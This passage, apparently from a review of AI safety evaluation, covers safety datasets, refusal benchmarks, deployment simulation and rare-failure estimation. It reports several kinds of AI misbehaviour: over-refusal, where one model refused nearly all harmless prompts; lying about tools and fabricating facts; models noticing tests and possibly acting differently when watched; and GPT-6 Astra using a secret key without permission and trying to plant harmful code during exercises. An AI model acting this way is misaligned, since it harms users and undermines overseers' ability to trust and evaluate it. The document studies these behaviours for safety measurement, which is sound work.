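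OpenAI's program scored 0.5 out of 100 on Choi and colleagues' test of such technical requests, so a sample balanced using its labels would include similar user requests only by chance. Searching the logs by subject, as Kim and colleagues did for computer security, would probably find more.

Removing the real-world prompts lowered ExpGuard's average on public prompt benchmarks from 85.7 to 84.1, while its score on the specialist test went from 93.3 to 93.2. Removing 27,887 prompts that people, many of them researchers, had written for other safety datasets lowered the public average further, to 81.3. Users' prompts therefore helped here, but they were not clearly better, prompt for prompt, than those written for safety datasets.

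| Training set | Items | Users' own prompts | Items built on WildTeaming's tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 261,534 | none | 161,434 (62%) |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | 1,888 (2%) | about 40,400 (47%) |
| ExpGuard's training set | 56,653 | 8,859 (16%) | none reported |

None of these three sets teaches a model with the replies that the original chatbots gave.

### Later models and tests

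Ai2 used WildChat in both ordinary and safety training for Tülu 3, a family of open models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the first stage of training used 939,344 prompts. These included 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline, along with harmless counterparts. Another 100,000 came from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, to teach the model general chat. WildChat had a consent procedure, though a flawed one, but the team left out ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to have their conversations released or used for training.

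The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model without some of this data. Scores are out of 100, and the safety score is an average of six tests.

| First-stage training data | Safety | AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.1 | 12.4 |
| Without the safety sets | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 7.5 |

The safety datasets raised the safety score by 18 points without hurting general chat. WildChat's ordinary conversations improved general chat but slightly lowered safety, perhaps because GPT-4 had sometimes complied with harmful requests and the new model learned from those answers. Later stages of training undid some of the safety gain, and the finished model scored 85.5 on safety.

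Ai2 also removed training prompts that overlapped with its safety tests. It counted an overlap when runs of eight words or word fragments shared with a single training prompt made up more than half of a test prompt. This removed 5.4% of the WildChat conversations, but only 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. WildChat probably lost more because its users had copied well-known jailbreaks that also appear in the tests. Matching runs of words finds copied text, but it misses training prompts that use the same tactics as a test prompt in different words.

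For most skills, the team held out some tests during development to check whether its choices worked on unfamiliar questions. It held out none for safety, so the 93.1 score may partly reflect choices that suited the six safety tests it used during development.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which covers Ai2's next generation of models, reports results on WildJailbreak's test prompts with WildGuard judging the answers, so the same family of data supplies both the test prompts and the judge. If WildGuard misses a type of harm because WildTeaming rarely produced it, this test is unlikely to reveal the gap. The harmless prompts are still valuable because they can expose excessive refusal. One model in the comparison scored 99.6% on the harmful prompts and only 5.7% on the harmless ones, so it was refusing nearly everything.

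Other researchers now use WildJailbreak as a standard test. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from it to evaluate a defence that adjusts a model's numerical representation of a prompt. *Self-ReSET* (2026) used 250 of its prompts to measure resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks. These prompts are unfamiliar only to models not trained on WildJailbreak or something derived from it, which is hard to check because most companies do not publish their safety data.

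Reuse can also defeat the purpose of a dataset's design. WildGuardMix's training set contains 15,750 harmless jailbreak-style prompts, which Rao and colleagues included to stop guard models from reacting to style. *Trust The Typical* (2026) used WildGuardMix to test a method for detecting harmful prompts, but counted every jailbreak-style prompt as harmful, whatever its label. Its safe prompts came from ordinary instruction datasets. A detector could therefore do well by flagging anything that looked like a jailbreak, and flagging a harmless jailbreak-style prompt would be scored as correct.

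### The risks of relying on one source

Some safety researchers now draw heavily on WildJailbreak even when they need only plain harmful requests. Wu and Wei (2026) collected requests from 31 public sources for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study of probes, which are small classifiers that detect harm from a model's internal activity. WildJailbreak supplied 48,429 of the 69,454 requests (70%) in their first pool, and 140,406 of the 474,445 pairs with a recorded source (30%) in the finished dataset.

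For the first pool, Wu and Wei took the direct requests that GPT-4 had written before WildTeaming added any tactics, so nothing in them came from chatbot users. They had Claude rewrite each request the way a real person would type it and write a matching harmless request with as many of the same words as possible. ToxicChat, which contains messages from real people, supplied 399 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand.

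This is less of a problem for Wu and Wei than for a company building a guard model. They wanted to know how a probe's accuracy changes with the size of the model and the number of labels, so they needed a million examples more than they needed realistic ones. For their jailbreak dataset, they also placed the requests inside 257 templates from public collections of jailbreaks. But readers who see that the requests come from 31 sources might assume they are much more varied than they are.

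If many developers train on the same requests, their models are likely to have the same gaps. GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's requests from a list of risks that one team chose in 2024. A danger missing from that list, or one that GPT-4 described unrealistically, could be missing from every guard model trained on those requests. An attacker who found the gap in one product could try it on the others. Agreement between two guard models about a prompt would also be less reassuring than it seems, because both may have been trained on the same examples.

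A classifier can also learn the habits of whichever model wrote its training data. Wu and Wei tested 14 public safety datasets with a program that looks only at which words or short phrases appear. Depending on the dataset, it scored a random harmful example above a random harmless one 70% to nearly 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did not test WildJailbreak, but its harmless prompts were designed to look like harmful ones, which should make the two harder to tell apart by wording alone.

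Careful design does not remove the habits completely. While Claude was writing Wu and Wei's pairs, a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", the harmless side had 14,815 more. Rewriting many of these pairs roughly halved both figures. A probe could still gain a little accuracy by treating "never" as a sign of danger, but this shortcut would not help with real users.

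Datasets reuse one another's prompts, so the number of sources doesn't show how varied a collection is. Wu and Wei list Aegis 2.0, HH-RLHF and Do-Not-Answer as separate sources, but Choi and colleagues note that Aegis 2.0 contains prompts from the other two. Measuring that variety requires tracing each prompt to where it first appeared, which gets harder with every reuse. Wu and Wei no longer have the collection scripts for 17 of their 31 sources and could not trace the original requests behind more than 13,000 of their pairs.

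## Testing models on real users' prompts instead of researchers' prompts

Researchers can also test a new model by giving it users' prompts from chatbot logs and counting the bad replies. OpenAI reported in 2026 that replaying recent ChatGPT conversations predicted changes in common failures better than its sets of deliberately difficult prompts did. WildChat gave rougher estimates, but better ones than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. Neither source works well for very rare failures, and WildChat contains almost nothing that resembles an agent's work, so researchers still have to write their own tests for rare failures and agent tasks.

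### How benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use

Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another about three times as much as they resemble ordinary users' queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But when Kaur measured the distance between whole sets of prompts, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the users' queries, so a model that passes one benchmark could still do badly on the other.

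If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts of that kind. But ordinary users write different prompts, so the score sets no limit on how often the model fails on theirs. For example, a model might refuse every blunt command in AdvBench but answer whenever someone presents the same request as homework, and a benchmark without homework prompts would miss this.

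Even the 0.57% is optimistic, because it assumes that the 520 prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of one idea, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the average number in each family of similar prompts, and *ρ* measures how closely the model's results agree within a family, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (completely). With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would then have about a 76% chance of passing them all, compared with 59% if all 520 were independent.

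Logs also contain groups of similar prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used WildChat to study explanations of models' behaviour, kept at most five prompts from any group that began with the same 100 characters. Such a limit makes the test more varied, but the sample no longer reflects how often people sent each kind of prompt.

### WildChat in companies' system cards

A system card, or model card, is a document in which a company describes a new model and the tests it ran. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in their 2024 cards that they had used WildChat to test refusals.

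Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a test in which a good model should refuse most prompts from WildChat's toxic subset and few from its non-toxic subset. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, gives four models' results on this test and on XSTest, whose safe prompts researchers wrote to look dangerous.

| Model | Toxic WildChat prompts refused | Non-toxic WildChat prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
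|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |

The two tests of over-refusal rank the models in almost opposite orders. Haiku refused a third of XSTest's safe prompts but the smallest share of WildChat's non-toxic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on XSTest and second-worst on WildChat, where it refused about one in nine of the users' prompts labelled non-toxic. Someone who saw only the XSTest figures would have thought that it had almost stopped refusing harmless requests.

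Some of those refusals were probably right. WildChat's labels come from moderation classifiers, which miss many harmful requests, and a model that refuses the missed ones gets a worse score. The toxic column has the opposite flaw, since a perfect score requires a model to refuse every request the classifiers flagged, including harmless ones.

For its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) tested models only on toxic WildChat conversations, taking the 200 whose last user message scored highest in each category of its moderation program. This kept sexual content from filling the test, but it also selected the most blatant requests, which are probably the easiest to refuse. GPT-4o replied safely 94.5% of the time and o1 98%. On a harder set that OpenAI created, the figures were 71.3% and 92%, so the WildChat test left much less room to measure progress.

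OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* left out the WildChat test in January 2025, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* included it again a month later. For GPT-5, OpenAI used its newer Production Benchmarks, long conversations in several languages that it describes as representative of production data. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these benchmarks consist of difficult cases that existing models had not handled well, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. These private tests are harder and more current than WildChat, but outsiders can't run them.

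### How deployment simulation works

A set of difficult prompts can show whether a new model handles known problems better than the old one did, but it doesn't directly show how often each problem will come up in ordinary use. To estimate that, Williams and colleagues used a method they call deployment simulation, in which new models reply to conversations that people recently had with older ones.

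Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and someone planning a holiday has just asked GPT-5.2 to add up five hotel bills. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply, using tools and settings as close as possible to those it will have after release.
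3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking. In the hotel conversation, it might find that GPT-5.4 opened its web browser to do the sum and presented this as a search.
4. The researchers add any new kinds of failure to their list and settle the grading instructions, which they don't change afterwards. A grading model then checks every reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the prediction.
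5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with GPT-5.4, so the researchers can see how accurate the prediction was.

They took conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

To compare a predicted rate *p* with the actual rate *q*, Williams and colleagues use a multiplicative error:

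error = max(*p*/*q*, *q*/*p*)

If a failure happens in 10 of every 100,000 replies, predictions of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A perfect prediction has an error of 1×. The formula doesn't work if either rate is zero, so the researchers add half a case to each count and one to each total before dividing.

### How accurate the predictions were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as harassment, made-up facts and lying about tools. The table gives five of their results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

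| Failure | Predicted | Actual | Error | GPT-5.2's rate | Error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 25.0 | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 65.0 | 3.2× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 56.0 | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 267.7 | 1.2× |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 11.0 | 3.2× |

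OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across several releases. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, because many rates barely differed between the two.

The simulation was more useful for the rates that did change, which are the ones a company most needs to know about before release. GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. For eight of those 11, the simulation's estimate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was.

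Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases over three releases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six cases that the Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a change.

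A set of hard prompts can also mispredict whether a failure will become more or less common in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation correctly predicted a decrease, but the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. GPT-5.1 may have done worse on the requests in that set and better on the more varied ones that users sent.

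To find out why some predictions were far off, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. Because the prompts were right, any difference from the real rates had to come from the technical set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for using the browser as a calculator. Without that problem, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's conversations would have been about 2.5×. This suggests that slightly outdated prompts cause limited error, but those conversations were only months old.

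### Whether models notice that they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To measure how recognisable different tests were, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

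The traditional tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception, but not AdvBench or HarmBench. Many were easy to recognise as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The production conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

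A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so Williams and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of such thoughts. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. The grader judged that these thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

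Newer models may detect simulations more often. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the difference between it and Astra's replays may exist because Astra's reasoning shows more suspicion in general.

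Williams and colleagues did not run these checks on WildChat, so the 5.38% does not apply to it. WildChat's prompts came from real people, but a current model might still classify them as tests. Some refer to 2023 as the present, and many came from people trying out a chatbot, which was one reason GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) comes closer to an answer by measuring how well models separate 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Some of the real ones come from ShareChat and WildBench, a benchmark of difficult WildChat prompts. But the score covers all the transcripts, so it doesn't show how often models mistake WildChat's conversations for tests.

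### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

Outside researchers can run a deployment simulation on WildChat, but they can't check whether the failure rates match real use. OpenAI could, because it also had its own production data. It had new models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those on ChatGPT.

OpenAI published two analyses. The July 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The June post by Sheahan and Carroll also covers GPT-5 and o3, an older reasoning model. The analyses give different figures because they cover different models and report accuracy differently.

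| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy with WildChat | mean error 2.44× | 95% of predictions within about 11× |
| Comparison with OpenAI's own conversations | mean error 1.75× | errors 1.86 times larger with WildChat |
| Mean error for misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Mean error for misalignment, grader does not see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

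Suppose WildChat gives a failure rate of 20 per 100,000. An error of 2.44× in either direction would put the true rate at about 8 or 49. An error of 11× would put it at about 2 or 220. The kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll tracked differed in frequency by a factor of up to about 10,000, so even estimates this rough help to separate common problems from rare ones. But they would not reliably show whether a company had halved the rate of a particular failure.

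WildChat was also only moderately good for comparing models. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5 models would fail less often in real use, and the predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason they weren't more accurate is that the models were quite similar. Another is chance, since a failure that happens on average four times in 100,000 replies could easily appear once or eight times in a sample of that size.

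One encouraging result suggests that WildChat can reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 was the first model in the series to use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Sheahan and Carroll found that it did so about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use. The chatbots in the original conversations had no browser, but a sum in one of those conversations was enough to trigger the behaviour in GPT-5.1.

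Sheahan and Carroll link six kinds of failure most closely to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other kinds. That number must use a different measure from the 3.6× in the table, because these are six of the eight kinds of misalignment in that average. The result still supports their conclusion that WildChat is a weak guide to agents' failures, but the size of the gap is unclear.

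Outsiders face a further obstacle because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning. The grader needs it to tell, for example, whether a model knew that a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning increased the average error only slightly in both analyses, and Williams and colleagues could not rule out chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A reply can sound confident whether or not the model was sure, so the grader has little evidence besides the reasoning.

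This validation covers only OpenAI's models. The earlier replies in WildChat's conversations also came from OpenAI's models, so the method might work less well for Claude or Gemini. Google and Anthropic could check this by comparing WildChat with their own production data, and Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to do so.

### Comparing models from different companies

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Companies have different rules about what a model may say, so the researchers did not give the judge OpenAI's list of failures.

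The researchers compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misbehaviour. Unlike WildChat, which contains real users' conversations, Petri generates artificial ones, often with many turns, designed to draw a model into behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, although the researchers had to infer some of the names in the Petri chart from release dates. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical order. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

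Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, a test on WildChat, which takes few resources to run, would provide some evidence about dangers that its users never raised. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as making things up or giving in too easily. In that case, the agreement would show only that both tests measure general quality.

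Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. The two sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two measures on which newer models do better would give similar rankings for a mix of old and new models. Comparing only models released at about the same time would show how much agreement remains.

GPT-5.4, the judge, might also favour models that OpenAI trained to follow the same policies. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this, and when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

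The choice of judge can greatly change the results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored answers to one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, using the methods of several benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while StrongREJECT's rated about 45% unsafe and JailbreakBench's about 12%. Using real users' prompts doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's predictions avoid part of it because OpenAI uses the same grader for both the predicted and the actual rate. If the grader misses half of all failures in both, the ratio between the rates stays the same, although both are too low.

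### Simulating agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems might also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected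 from guessing.

WildChat doesn't include the files and tool responses an agent would need, so an outsider could give an agent the prompts but would have to invent the rest. A public collection for testing agents would need to include this material, which would make it harder to publish safely because people's files and code may contain passwords and private documents.

### Failures too rare to appear in a log

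A random sample of conversations will probably miss a failure that is rare enough. The chance of seeing none in *n* conversations, given earlier as (1 − *p*)^*n*, is close to e^(−*np*) when the failure rate *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*np* ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3

The sample must therefore be large enough to contain about three cases of the failure on average. A sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations is large enough for failures that occur in at least 0.003% of conversations, or about one in 33,000.

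Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation with a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of finding it. A researcher would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance, several times the number in the full WildChat-4.8M. But a service handling a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

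One case may not be enough to reveal a kind of failure that nobody is looking for. For their audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to find only failures that occurred in more than about 0.003% of them (about 20 cases on average). The sample was seven times larger than the one from WildChat, but the limit was about the same because it takes more examples to discover a new kind of failure than to count a known one.

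Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce a harmful answer if a model answers it many times. The risk from the worst prompts grows in a regular way as the set gets larger, so researchers can extend the trend to larger sets. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the tests on misuse.

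*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Suppose the less safe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 2,000 times less likely from the original. The original's estimated rate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original directly would take about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

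This method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so researchers still need prompts that represent real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied cases where models use extreme amounts of computing resources and found that their estimated probability varied a lot with the set of prompts. Logs could provide a realistic set, but neither forecasting nor importance sampling can reveal the danger of a request unlike anything in the log, such as one that makes sense only for a model with new abilities.

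### What researcher-written tests still do better

Researchers can write a test for something that has never happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A random sample of WildChat might contain no requests for such help, and any it did contain would probably come from people with little idea of what to ask next.

Red-teamers can also adapt to a model's replies. Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't show what happens when a person reads a refusal and tries another approach. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra separately against automated attackers that change their strategy over several turns.

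Kaur calculates how much evidence a failed attack of this kind provides. In a hypothetical example, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the red team fails on 90% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

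The calculation works only if the red team is much better at breaking unsafe models than safe ones. If it also broke 85% of safe models, failing to break a model would reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur recommends that companies measure a red team's success on a model known to be unsafe, but few report doing so. A hundred attempts by one person who learns from each reply count as one trial, because the attempts aren't independent.

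GPT-6 Astra's results differed widely between the two kinds of test. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour (0.063%), such as using a secret key without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

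Ordinary coding tasks rarely put a model in that position, so a much larger simulation might not have found the problem. The exercises were also simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be. The institute does not yet know how much that affected what Astra did.
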